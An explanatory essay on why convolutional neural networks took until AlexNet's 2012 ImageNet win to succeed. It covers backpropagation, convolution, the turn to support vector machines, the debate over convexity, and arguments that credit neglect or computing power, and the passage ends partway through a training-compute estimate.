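# Algorithmic Insight versus Computing Power in the Deep-Learning Breakthrough of 2012

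## Convolutional networks, the ImageNet competition and the dispute over 2012

The deep-learning breakthrough of 2012 was AlexNet's victory in the ImageNet competition, a yearly contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet, an image-recognition program, at the University of Toronto. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet was a neural network, a program of many simple units joined by numbers that it adjusts as it trains on examples. Few computer-vision researchers used neural networks at the time, but most did within about two years. The present boom in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, dates from this result.

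Kunihiko Fukushima described the layout of convolutional networks in 1980, and by 1989 Yann LeCun's group at AT&T Bell Laboratories was training networks of this kind to read handwritten postcodes. Researchers still disagree about why the method took more than twenty years to win, and their answers bear on how far progress in AI depends on ideas and how far on computing power and data.

### How a neural network learns

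A unit in a neural network takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple curve. The weights, with one added constant per unit, are the network's parameters. The units stand in layers. The lowest layer receives the pixels of the picture, each layer passes its outputs to the next, and the top layer gives one score for each category. If $y_i$ is the output of a unit and $w_{ji}$ the weight on its connection to unit $j$ above it, then unit $j$ computes

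$$x_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\, y_i, \qquad y_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x_j}}.$$

Training starts from small random weights. The program runs the examples through the network and measures the total error $E$, which is half the sum of the squared differences between the actual and desired outputs. It then has to calculate, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower $E$, and how steeply. This is harder for a weight in the middle of the network, because it affects the output only through the units and weights above it.

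Backpropagation finds all these slopes in one backward pass, as Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams showed in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986). At the top layer, the slope of the error with respect to each output is the output minus its target. The chain rule converts this into a slope for every weight that feeds the top layer and every output of the layer below. The algorithm repeats this step for each lower layer, down to the pixels. Each weight then moves against its slope, $\Delta w = -\varepsilon\, \partial E/\partial w$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small step size, and the cycle begins again.

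This downhill walk can in principle stop in a local minimum, a set of weights that no small change improves although much better sets exist elsewhere. Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged this but reported, from experience and without proof, that it very rarely did harm in practice. The computer-vision researcher Jitendra Malik recalled in Communications of the ACM in 2017 that people were still raising this worry when they first saw AlexNet's results.

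### Convolution and shared filters

In the plainest kind of network every unit in the first layer has a connection to every pixel. A convolutional network instead slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture and does the same sum at each stop. Take a picture four pixels wide and four high, with 0 for black and 1 for white, and a filter two pixels square that subtracts the left-hand pixels from the right-hand ones:

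```
picture        filter       result
0 0 1 1        -1  1        0 2 0
0 0 1 1        -1  1        0 2 0
0 0 1 1                     0 1 0
0 0 0 0
```

In the top left corner, the filter covers four black pixels and gives 0. One step to the right, it covers black pixels on its left and white pixels on its right, and the sum is (−1×0) + (1×1) + (−1×0) + (1×1) = 2. After another step, it covers four white pixels, whose values cancel to 0. The nine sums together form a feature map, which shows where the feature occurs. The feature here is a vertical edge, and the middle column of the map marks it, with the value falling to 1 at the bottom, where the edge ends. If the white block were one pixel further to the right, the marks in the map would move one place to the right but otherwise stay the same.

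A person chose the weights in this example, but in a convolutional network backpropagation finds them. Each layer has several filters, and their maps become the input of the next layer.

The example uses four weights to compute nine outputs. It would need 36 if each output had its own weights for its four pixels, and 144 if each output were connected to the whole picture. The reduction is much larger in a network of realistic size. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues presented one such network, LeNet-5, in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998). Its first layer has 122,304 connections but only 156 parameters: 25 weights and a constant for each of six filters.

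Fewer parameters matter because of a problem called overfitting, in which a network does well on the examples it trained on and badly on new ones. LeCun and colleagues gave a rule of thumb for the size of the gap:

$$E_{\text{test}} - E_{\text{train}} = k\,(h/P)^{\alpha}.$$

Here $P$ is the number of training examples, $h$ is a measure of the network's capacity to fit arbitrary patterns, $k$ is a constant and $\alpha$ lies between 0.5 and 1. Collecting more examples or using a network with less capacity can narrow the gap. Sharing filters reduces capacity with little loss of what is useful for pictures, so a convolutional network needs less training data. Convolution does less to reduce computation. Looking at only a few pixels at a time saves arithmetic, but sharing a weight across a thousand positions does not, since the computer must still do the multiplication at each position.

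### The approach that convolutional networks had to beat

Most computer-vision researchers in 2010 classified pictures in two steps. A fixed program reduced each picture to a list of measurements that its designers thought informative, and a general-purpose classifier then learned to assign these lists to categories. These measurements are the hand-designed features of the older literature.

The University of Oxford's 2012 entry was typical. According to ImageNet's results page (2012), the program cut each photograph into many small overlapping patches at several scales. For each patch it recorded colour statistics and a descriptor called SIFT, which summarises the directions in which brightness changes. It then compared the patches with a statistical model of patches in general and recorded how they differed from it. This produced about 135,000 numbers for each of the two kinds of measurement.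 One support vector machine per category then multiplied each number in the combined list by a learned weight and added up the results to score how well the picture fitted the category.

A support vector machine chooses its weights so that the boundary between members and non-members of a category has the widest possible margin. It appealed to a mathematically minded field because its training problem has a single best solution and no poor local minima, and because theory offers guarantees about its performance on new examples. But it can only work with the measurements it receives. LeCun and colleagues had complained in 1998 that accuracy in such systems depended largely on the designer's skill in choosing features, and that this work had to be redone for each new problem. Both approaches used learning, but the hand-designed systems confined most of it to the last step, whereas a convolutional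 network learns every step from the pixels up.

### From Fukushima to AlexNet

The convolutional layout goes back to Fukushima's *Neocognitron* (1980), which he modelled on what physiologists had found in the visual system of cats and monkeys. He arranged cells in sheets, and all the cells in a sheet responded to the same pattern at different positions. A second kind of cell responded whenever any cell in a small group in the preceding sheet did, so the network could still detect a pattern that had shifted slightly. The network learned from unlabelled patterns by strengthening the connections of whichever cells responded most.

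LeCun's group kept the alternating layers but trained them with backpropagation. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989), LeCun, Boser and colleagues used labelled digits from United States mail, each shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. Their network had 98,442 connections and 2,578 parameters, and training took about three days on a workstation. It misclassified 3.4% of the test digits. To reduce the error rate on handwritten digits to 1%, it had to reject 9% of them as too uncertain to classify. By 1998 the larger LeNet-5, with 60,000 parameters, was the core of a commercial system that read millions of bank cheques.

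AlexNet came fourteen years later. It has eight layers of adjustable weights, only one more than LeNet-5, but 60 million parameters, a thousand times as many. Its input is a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers, compared with about a thousand for LeNet-5. Timothy B. Lee, in *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* (Understanding AI, 2024), considers size the only difference that mattered. His view is one side of the dispute, because AlexNet also used several newer techniques that its makers thought important.

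### The competition and the result

ImageNet is a database of about 15 million labelled photographs, published in 2009. For the competition, the organisers chose 1,000 of its categories, from dog breeds to household objects, and gave every team the same training set of about 1.2 million images. The teams then labelled new pictures without seeing the correct answers. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the scoring. A program names five categories for each picture, and the top-5 error is the share of pictures for which the correct label is not among the five. Random guessing would give a top-5 error of 99.5%. Allowing five guesses is reasonable because a photograph may show several objects but has a label for only one.

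| Year | Entry | Approach | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC (winner) | Hand-designed features, support vector machine | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox (winner) | Hand-designed features, support vector machines | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Tokyo (runner-up) | Hand-designed features, other linear classifiers | 26.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet (winner) | Convolutional networks | 15.3% |
| 2013 | Clarifai (winner) | Convolutional networks | 11.7% |
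| 2015 | ResNet (winner) | Convolutional network | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet (winner) | Convolutional network | 2.25% |

The categories and test pictures changed somewhat between years, so small differences in the table mean little. Even so, the best hand-designed system of 2012 was no better than the best of 2011. For comparison, a trained person has an error rate of about 5% on the task, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

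AlexNet's 15.3% error rate came from combining seven networks. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) reported in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that one network alone had an error rate of 18.2%. Averaging the predictions of five networks reduced it to 16.4%, and adding two more that had first trained on the whole of ImageNet reduced it to 15.3%. Of the 10.9 points between AlexNet and the runner-up, a single network trained on the supplied pictures accounts for 8.0, averaging for 1.8, and the extra networks with their extra data for 1.1. The Tokyo team also averaged several classifiers, so comparing its result with a single network's puts AlexNet at a disadvantage. An analysis by ImageNet (2013) found AlexNet ahead of the runner-up in nearly all categories.

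### Four views and three meanings of "cause"

Five things contributed to this result. The first was the basic idea of a convolutional network trained by backpropagation. The second was a set of smaller inventions, such as a simpler activation function and dropout, which randomly switches off half the units in some layers during training to reduce overfitting. The third was computing power from two GPUs, graphics chips made for video games that do many simple calculations at once. The fourth was ImageNet, and the fifth was the willingness of able people to work on neural networks when most of the field did not.

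Nobody disputes that the basic idea was in place by 1989, but researchers disagree about why the breakthrough came only in 2012. One view is that the method already worked around 1990 and researchers overlooked it for two decades. Another is that computers were too slow until GPUs became fast and easy to program. A third is that the computers would have been of little use without a very large set of labelled photographs, which nobody had before ImageNet. A fourth is that the breakthrough depended on smaller inventions, without which a big network would have trained too slowly or overfitted.

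Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, who built AlexNet, have supported all four explanations. When Communications of the ACM reprinted their paper in 2017, they added a prologue in which they criticised the field for rejecting work on neural networks and attributed the disappointments of the 1980s to a shortage of both labelled data and computing power. In an epilogue they called ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient". Much of the original paper describes the new techniques. These explanations need not conflict, because "What caused it?" is a loose question, and people who answer it tend to have one of three narrower questions in mind.

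They may be asking what was necessary. Lee uses this sense when he says that AlexNet would have failed without ImageNet and would have been impossible without CUDA, the software that opened Nvidia's GPUs to uses other than graphics. But many other things were also necessary, including backpropagation and perhaps the habit of posting holiday pictures on the internet, which Malik mentions as a source of photographs to label. Necessary conditions also cannot be ranked or given percentages of the credit, because the loss of any one of them would have prevented the result.

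They may instead be asking what arrived last, which would help explain why the breakthrough came in 2012 and not in 2002. Backpropagation was too old to explain the timing, whether or not it was necessary. Nvidia announced CUDA in 2006, ImageNet appeared in 2009, and Hinton's group described dropout only in the summer of 2012. Dropout was therefore the latest to arrive, but hardly anyone would call it the cause of the deep-learning boom, and in 2017 Malik wrote that it was "not so crucial any more". Computing power has no clear arrival date, because it grew year by year and any date depends on how much one thinks the job required.

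The third possibility is to ask which ingredient was scarcest, in the sense that a little more of it would have improved results most. The answer can change with the date. In 2012, Krizhevsky and colleagues had ImageNet, and they found that GPU memory and how long they were willing to train limited the size of their network. They also had to fight overfitting, a sign that 1.2 million pictures were not plentiful either. In the early 1990s, according to Lee, LeCun lacked a fast enough computer, and even with a supercomputer he would have lacked the pictures to train on.

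Some of the dispute arises because people are answering different questions. ImageNet could have been necessary even if computing power was the scarcest ingredient. A list of ingredients also does not explain why the breakthrough came in 2012. LeCun and colleagues wrote in 1998 that cheap fast machines, large databases and powerful learning methods had together transformed handwriting recognition, and people now give nearly the same list for 2012, although the harder task required more data and computing power. The views do conflict over what would have happened in other circumstances, such as whether a determined team in 2005 would have got a network like AlexNet to work with the computers it could have bought and the pictures it could have paid people to label.

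## The view that a working method was overlooked for two decades

Some researchers hold that AlexNet vindicated a design that had worked since about 1990, and that the field was largely to blame for the long wait. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) quotes a computer-vision researcher's account of the workshop where Krizhevsky presented the result. In this account, Fei-Fei Li, who had led the creation of ImageNet, asked LeCun whether the winning network really differed from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, and LeCun replied that they were exactly the same. According to LeCun (2013), in *Scene Understanding With Deep Learning*, Hinton said at the 2012 meeting of NIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, that his group had trained AlexNet with all the tricks LeCun had come up with in twenty years, plus dropout.

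There is good evidence that convolutional networks were useful long before 2012, but it is harder to establish whether other researchers had poor reasons for not using them.

### Where convolutional networks worked before 2012

The method was first used to read handwriting. After the postcode experiments of 1989, AT&T put its cheque reader into service in 1996. In the early 2000s LeCun's technology read between 10% and 20% of all cheques in the United States, according to a biography of him published in 2015 by CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. Banks had no stake in disputes among machine-learning researchers and lost money when an amount was misread, so their use of the technology is better evidence that it worked than a good score on a test its inventors chose.

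Microsoft used convolutional networks for handwriting recognition from the early 2000s. In *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, three of its researchers, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt (2003), advised engineers to get the largest training set they could, enlarge it with distorted copies of the images, and prefer convolutional networks to fully connected ones. Platt had also devised one of the standard algorithms for training support vector machines, so he was not a partisan of neural networks.

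Convolutional networks, which researchers applied to face detection from 1993, suited that task for a different reason. A face may be anywhere in a picture, so a detector has to examine every position. An ordinary classifier repeats all its calculations for each window, even though neighbouring windows overlap almost completely. A convolutional network can compute its feature maps once for the whole picture and reuse them for every window. LeCun calculated that a convolutional network with a 96×96-pixel window needs 232 million multiplications to scan a 480×480-pixel picture, while a non-convolutional detector of the same size, moved 12 pixels at a time, needs 5,083 million. The Japanese company NEC deployed convolutional networks to detect faces and people in 2005 and to recognise gender and age in 2010. Other groups used them to trace structures in microscope images and to help off-road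 robots tell open ground from obstacles.

All these tasks involve a few categories and plenty of examples. Recognising objects in general is harder, and the best early evidence on it comes from LeCun, Huang and Bottou's *Learning Methods for Generic Object Recognition with Invariance to Pose and Lighting* (2004). They bought 50 toys, ten each of animals, human figures, aeroplanes, trucks and cars, and painted them the same green so that only shape could identify them. Using a turntable and two cameras, they took 194,400 photographs from many angles and under six kinds of lighting. They trained the programs on five toys of each kind and tested them on the other five.

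A convolutional network with 90,575 parameters misclassified 6.6% of the test pictures. The best support vector machine misclassified 12.6%, and only after the researchers had shrunk the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels and discarded one of the two camera views. Its training on the full pictures did not finish in any manageable time. The team then made larger training sets, of up to 291,600 images, by shifting and rotating the toys and placing them on cluttered backgrounds. Sets of that size were too large for support vector machines, but the convolutional network handled them, with an error rate of 16.7% on the most cluttered scenes.

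This was a real success, but to a vision researcher it was weaker evidence than it seems. LeCun's team had built the test themselves. They had also given the support vector machines raw or compressed pixels, whereas a vision researcher would have supplied carefully designed features such as SIFT. The experiment therefore showed that learning features from pixels was much better than using no features, but not whether it was better than using the features most of the field relied on.

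### The turn to support vector machines

The people who turned the field towards support vector machines knew about convolutional networks. Guyon (2016) recalls in *Data Mining History* that she worked in Larry Jackel's group at Bell Labs in the 1990s with LeCun, Léon Bottou, Yoshua Bengio and Vladimir Vapnik, the theorist behind support vector machines. The method took shape there in 1991, when Bernhard Boser programmed an algorithm of Vapnik's and Guyon contributed the "kernel trick". Boser had co-authored LeCun's 1989 paper on digit reading.

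The kernel trick lets a support vector machine behave as if it had expanded each input into an enormous list of features, without computing the list. Hinton (2012), in the lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*, described the result as a large layer of fixed features followed by one layer of learned weights. He added that each training example can equally well be seen as a feature, which measures how closely a new picture resembles that example. This second description makes it easier to see why large image collections caused trouble. The machine has to keep many of its training examples and compare every new picture with them. In the toy experiment it kept 2,000 to 3,000 examples for each pair of categories.

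For most problems of the 1990s this did not matter, and the advantages were considerable. In a tutorial, Campbell (2000) listed three: training has a convex cost function (explained below), there are few settings to adjust, and nobody has to find the right architecture by experiment. The designer of a neural network had to choose the number of layers, the number and size of the filters, the step size and the starting weights, and a bad choice could ruin the result. Law (2011) notes in *A Simple Introduction to Support Vector Machines* that support vector machines reached an error rate of 1.1% on handwritten digits, the same as LeNet-4, a carefully built convolutional network from LeCun's group. Hearst (1998), in *Support vector machines*, described impressive results in sorting texts by subject.

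Hinton conceded in his lecture that support vector machines needed less expertise than neural networks, gave repeatable results and had a much better theory. He thought them a sensible choice for problems with fewer than about a hundred measurements, a lot of noise and a simple underlying pattern. But he argued that images and speech have an elaborate structure that a program can capture only by learning several layers of features.

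### The argument over convexity

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Any valley in such a surface is the lowest one, so a program that always moves downhill will end up at the best solution wherever it starts. Training a support vector machine is a problem of this kind. Given examples $x_i$ with labels $t_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, a simple version chooses the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

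$$\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - t_i(w\cdot x_i + b)\bigr).$$

The first term favours a wide margin between the categories, the second penalises examples that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side, and $C$ sets the balance between them. Both terms are convex, so their sum is too.

Neural networks lose this property as soon as they have two layers of weights. Take the smallest possible case, in which the input is 1, the network multiplies it by a weight $w_1$ and then by a weight $w_2$, and the desired output is 1. The error is

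$$E = \tfrac12\,(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2.$$

The error is zero when both weights are 1 and when both are −1, but it is ½ at the midpoint, where both are 0. The line between the two solutions passes below the error surface there, so the surface is not convex.

In the 1990s and 2000s, many researchers treated the non-convexity of neural networks as close to a disqualification because they feared that training would stop in a poor local minimum. A pioneer of deep learning in France told Cardon and colleagues that reviewers repeatedly objected that neural networks "aren't convex".

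But a nonconvex surface can have no poor local minima, as the example with two weights shows. Apart from the solutions, its surface is level only where both weights are 0. That point is a saddle, like a mountain pass, and the error falls from there if the weights increase together or decrease together. At a local minimum, the surface does not fall in any direction. A network with millions of weights has millions of directions, and the usual explanation for why training succeeds is that, while the error is still high, at least one of them almost always leads down. Large networks are also highly redundant. Swapping two units in a layer, together with their connections, leaves the output unchanged, so every good solution has a vast number of equally good copies.

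Malik wrote in 2017 that the practical evidence for the training method's reliability was compelling, but that there was still no convincing theory to explain it. By then, researchers were no longer waiting for such a theory before using the method.

Hinton showed his students two bets that Jackel and Vapnik had made on this question in 1995. Jackel bet that by 2000 there would be a theoretical explanation of why big networks trained by backpropagation worked well on large datasets, and Vapnik bet against him. Vapnik also bet that nobody would be using such networks by 2005. Jackel lost the first bet and Vapnik lost the second.

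LeCun had a sharper objection to the demand for convexity. In 2004, he and his colleagues pointed out that the support vector machine's problem can be convex because the machine learns from the labels only in its last layer. The guarantee is only about the best use of a given set of features, not whether the features are any good. It also doesn't limit how long the computer needs to find the solution. On the full-size pictures of toys, a unique best solution existed, but the computer could not reach it. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun compared the field's preference for provable methods to looking for lost keys under a street light, and blamed it for the abandonment of neural networks for more than ten years.

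The sceptics were right, though, that networks with many layers often failed to train. Hinton attributed this to starting weights that were too small, which made the slopes that backpropagation computes shrink towards zero as they passed down through the layers. The error then stops falling, just as it would at a local minimum. Researchers who tried such networks and gave up usually blamed local minima, which was the wrong diagnosis.

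### Rejected papers and the support from CIFAR

Cardon and colleagues date the worst period from 1995 to 2007, when institutional support was rare and conferences rejected papers on neural networks. Malik remembered a joke that putting "neural network" in a title lowered a paper's chance of acceptance at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS). The computer-vision researcher in *Neurons spike back* recalled that nobody in his laboratory wanted to have lunch with LeCun when he visited as a guest professor. Pascal Fua, a vision researcher in Lausanne, said in an interview in RSIP Vision's *CVPR Daily* (2020) that as a doctoral student he was told neural networks did not work and that he should not touch them. He followed the advice, so he knew very little about them in 2012.

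Hinton, LeCun and Bengio kept a small community going with support from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research-funding body. When NIPS refused their papers in 2007, according to Cardon and colleagues, they organised their own meeting and took participants by road to a hotel in Vancouver. In a talk there called "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?", LeCun presented results in which neural networks beat support vector machines. He argued that if a method works without a guarantee, the theory needs to change, and he called the field's condition "convexitis".

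Cardon and colleagues exaggerate when they call CIFAR the group's exclusive source of support. LeCun (2008) mentions in his lecture slides, *Deep Learning*, that DARPA, the American military research agency, was paying his team to develop vision for an off-road robot. Although his method met resistance, LeCun himself was not an outcast. He was programme chair of CVPR in 2006 and served on the editorial boards of leading journals.

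Some of the rejections are stronger evidence than others that the method was overlooked. In slides for another lecture, LeCun (2013) marked a 2008 paper he wrote with Koray Kavukcuoglu and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato as "rejected by every conference". The paper described a fast approximation of a slow method for finding features, which is quite different from the network that won in 2012. Leading conferences also reject most submissions, so a list of rejections proves little unless the reasons are known.

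Clément Farabet, LeCun and colleagues submitted a paper on scene parsing, the task of labelling every pixel in a picture by the kind of object it belongs to, to the 2012 CVPR conference. Their convolutional network could process a small photograph in less than a second on an ordinary processor, and LeCun lists it as the best method on three scene-parsing datasets, at least two of which other groups had created. CVPR rejected the paper. This is almost certainly the rejection that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe in the 2017 prologue to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They say the reviewers objected that the system used neural networks and therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the work the same year.

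The reviewers' position had some basis, because many people in computer vision wanted to know why a system worked. A designer who chooses each feature can explain the choice, whereas a list of learned weights provides very little explanation. Yet the two approaches were more alike than they seemed. The standard program of the time filtered the picture for edges, applied a nonlinear step, and pooled the results over small areas, then repeated these steps with a second set of patterns before passing the outcome to a classifier. LeCun observed that a convolutional network goes through nearly the same stages, but with learned filters.

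### What the sceptics had right

Malik has described himself as one of the sceptics. He wrote that before 2012 mainstream vision researchers did not think neural networks could compete with their hand-designed features, and that he told Hinton convincing them would require results on the real-world datasets they used. They regarded MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, as a toy problem.

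The networks had been doing badly on real photographs. The usual test in the mid-2000s was Caltech-101, a collection of pictures of 101 kinds of object, and researchers commonly trained on 30 pictures of each kind. LeCun reported in 2008 that a convolutional network trained only on these labelled pictures got 20% right, while a system with fixed filters and a simple classifier got 59%. The table combines these results with others from his slides, on which he based his case for neural networks. It lists them all as error rates, in order of the number of training images.

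| Test | Training images | Convolutional network | Rival method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 photographs | about 3,000 | 80% | 41% (fixed features) |
| Toys, plain backgrounds | 24,300 | 6.0% | 11.6% (support vector machine) |
| MNIST digits | 60,000 | 0.62% | 1.40% (support vector machine) |
| Toys, cluttered scenes | 291,600 | 7.8% | 43.3% (support vector machine) |

The convolutional network made twice as many errors as its rival with about 3,000 images, but fewer than a fifth as many with nearly 300,000. LeCun concluded that convolutional networks win when labelled examples are plentiful, and he conceded that hand-designed features with a kernel classifier were "the only architecture that can work" with 30 examples per category. The tests differed in more than size, however, since the three that the networks won had at most ten categories and contained no ordinary photographs of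 objects. A reader in 2008 might have predicted the 2012 result from these figures, but only by extrapolating from digits and painted toys to a thousand categories of object in everyday photographs. Vision researchers understandably wanted to see it done first.

They also found the networks hard to use. The researcher who told Cardon and colleagues about the lunches said that only five laboratories knew how to train them, and that his own had tried and failed. He remembered LeCun announcing a ten-layer network that did as well as a support vector machine. His colleagues asked what was new, since it worked no better than the last one, and LeCun blamed the shortage of data. A method that only its inventors can get to work may still be good, but others have reason to discount the results until they can repeat them.

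It is more awkward for the overlooked-method view that the method's own champions had partly moved on from it in the years before 2012. From 2006 LeCun, Hinton and Bengio put much of their effort into unsupervised pre-training, in which each layer first learns to represent unlabelled pictures and the labels are used only at the end. They had good reason to, since labelled pictures were scarce and pre-training raised LeCun's score on Caltech-101 from 20% to 54%. But this only brought the networks roughly level with hand-designed systems, and Malik judged that the whole line of work achieved little on the benchmarks the field cared about. AlexNet did not use pre-training and learned from labelled pictures alone, much as LeCun's networks had in 1989.

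Other results in LeCun's 2008 slides support the view that a working method was overlooked. One of his systems with a single layer of learned filters scored 16% on Caltech-101 when it passed the filters' outputs through the traditional S-shaped curve, and 51% when it took their absolute values instead. Part of the weakness on photographs thus came from a detail that was easy to change once identified. If many more laboratories had been working on such networks, one of them might have found it years earlier.

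### Whether the neglect was a mistake

Most of the testimony about neglect comes from the side that won. Hinton and LeCun have told the story many times, and the three researchers whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed all took part in the revival of neural networks. People who succeed after a long struggle tend to remember the obstacles well, but they can be less accurate about other details. For example, the researcher who described the lunches and the 2012 workshop said AlexNet had 100 million parameters, when it had 60 million.

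The researchers whose approach won disagree about this history. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote in Nature in 2015 that the mainstream had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until the 2012 competition. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratory in Switzerland had won image-recognition contests with GPU-trained networks in 2011, disputed this in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"*. Like them, he is an interested party, and he acknowledges in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) that his work as a historian may look like a conflict of interest.

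Citation counts suggest that the neglect was real but limited to some fields. Cardon and colleagues compared publications on neural networks with those on symbolic AI, which builds programs out of explicit rules, and found that neural networks were clearly more influential from the mid-1990s, during their supposed neglect. The comparison leaves out support vector machines, so it cannot measure the shift within machine learning, but it does show that scientists in general had not forgotten neural networks. Malik and Fua provide better evidence of neglect, because they had nothing to gain by admitting that they had dismissed a method that turned out to work.

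Malik doubted that the networks could match hand-designed systems on real photographs, said what would change his mind, and changed it when the evidence arrived. His doubt was correct for all or nearly all of the time he held it. Fua, by contrast, avoided the subject because of its reputation, and a reputation can persist after the facts behind it have changed. The reviewers who objected to the lack of convexity, or to neural networks as such, had weaker reasons than Malik or Fua. They were applying a rule about what kind of method deserved attention, and by 2012 they were applying it to a system that outperformed its rivals on other people's data.

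It was reasonable for most vision researchers in 2005 to use support vector machines, because their datasets held a few thousand pictures. It was much less reasonable to make it hard for a minority to publish work on other methods. When researchers don't know which approach will win, it makes sense to support several, and a dozen more laboratories would have cost little. Choosing which methods to support was harder than it looks in hindsight, because many other unfashionable methods had devoted supporters and never succeeded. But few of them had been used to read a tenth of a country's cheques, as neural networks had, or had shown an advantage that kept growing with the size of the training set.

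A more receptive field might not have produced the breakthrough much sooner. In his 2012 lecture, Hinton said that backpropagation had failed in the 1990s because computers were thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. He rejected the explanations that it lacked theory or could not train several layers. If his figures are even roughly right, researchers in 1995 would still have lacked the computers and data to build anything like AlexNet, however receptive they were, and neglect can have delayed the breakthrough by only a few years.

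## The view that computing power was the missing ingredient

Another possible explanation for the long wait, based on Hinton's figures, is that convolutional networks were a good idea but nobody had enough computing power to run them at a useful size. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton made a similar argument in their 2017 prologue to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*.

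In the 1980s, backpropagation was most disappointing on networks with many layers, which should have given the best results. Many researchers concluded that such networks were too hard to train from random starting weights. The prologue calls this conclusion incorrect and says the networks needed far more labelled data and "hugely more computation".

AlexNet's creators tested the effect of size in 2012. A one-GPU network with about half as many filters had a top-5 error rate 1.2 percentage points higher than the full two-GPU network. All their experiments suggested that they could get better results simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

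### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of programs that learn by trial and error), has made the best-known general argument for the importance of computing power. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation beat methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. He attributes this mainly to the exponentially falling price of computation. Researchers tend to work as if the amount of computation available to them were fixed. If it were, the main way to improve a program would be to build in knowledge of its subject. This helps for a while, but the gains level off, and over a period slightly longer than a typical project, enough computation becomes available for a more general method to overtake the program.

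In 1997, a chess computer that relied on massive search defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. The same pattern appeared in Go twenty years later. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton writes that computer-vision researchers used to search for edges, simple solid shapes or SIFT features, but have now discarded all of these for networks that keep only convolution and certain kinds of invariance.

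That exception matters because convolution is itself built on human knowledge about pictures, namely that neighbouring pixels belong together and that the same feature can appear anywhere. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote that even ImageNet was too small to specify the task, and that AlexNet needed such prior knowledge to compensate for the missing data. In 2012 a method with less built-in knowledge beat methods with more, which is a weaker result than computation beating knowledge outright. Sutton's argument also predicts which kind of method will win in the long run but not when, so someone who accepted it in 1990 would have backed convolutional networks without knowing that the breakthrough was 22 years away.

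Sutton has since been more cautious about the lesson than many people who cite the essay. Many people regard large language models, the programs behind chatbots, as its greatest success. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about them in *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton replied that they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, since they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. He also said that the lesson was an observation about one 70-year period and need not hold for the next 70 years.

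According to a February 2026 reassessment on Econlib, an economics website, scaling works, but its efficiency depends on human insight into how to structure the systems. In economists' terms, computers and researchers are complements, so more of one makes the other more valuable. One reader replied that better general learning methods do not refute Sutton. That is fair, since Sutton objects to building in knowledge of the subject, and a general method such as dropout contains no knowledge of pictures.

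### Who gets the credit

In a section of his history called "It's the Hardware, Stupid!", Schmidhuber argues that the recent successes of algorithms from the last millennium would have been impossible without faster computers. He starts from Konrad Zuse's Z3 of 1941, which performed about one operation per second, and estimates that computation has since become ten times cheaper every five years, or by a factor of $10^{16}$ over 80 years. This account reflects well on the inventors of old algorithms, including Schmidhuber, because it implies that their ideas were sound and needed only faster computers.

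The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2022), in *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, starts from much the same facts but is inclined to credit the leap to thousands of engineers, because he thinks the LeCun of 1989 would have found AlexNet's architecture and training algorithm extremely recognisable. These engineers made chips faster and hard drives bigger, developed GPUs and CUDA, and built Google's image search and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the online marketplace through which ImageNet's creators hired people to check the labels. In Karpathy's account, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton did the "final assembly". He finds it hard to name any one thing that could have brought AlexNet forward by ten years, beyond supporting the large organisations that improve such infrastructure.

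A reader answered him with the example of James Watt, whose improved steam engine leaked until John Wilkinson adapted a technique for boring cannon to make accurate cylinders. The comparison is good, but few people would conclude from it that Watt merely assembled the engine. Several items on Karpathy's list also supplied pictures and labels, not computation, so his argument supports infrastructure in general more than computing power.

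### How much more computation AlexNet needed

The amount of computing used is easier to establish than how much credit it deserves. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* follows the usual convention of counting a multiply-add as two floating-point operations, or FLOP. In a multiply-add, a unit multiplies one input by its weight and adds the result to its sum. Training takes about three times as much computation as just running the network, because it adds a backward pass that takes about twice as much work as the forward pass. The backward pass has to find slopes both for the weights and for the outputs of the layer below.

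LeCun's group built more than one postcode network in 1989. One of them needed about 64,000 multiply-adds per image and trained on 7,291 digits, which it went through 23 times, making 167,693 presentations. Its training compute was therefore

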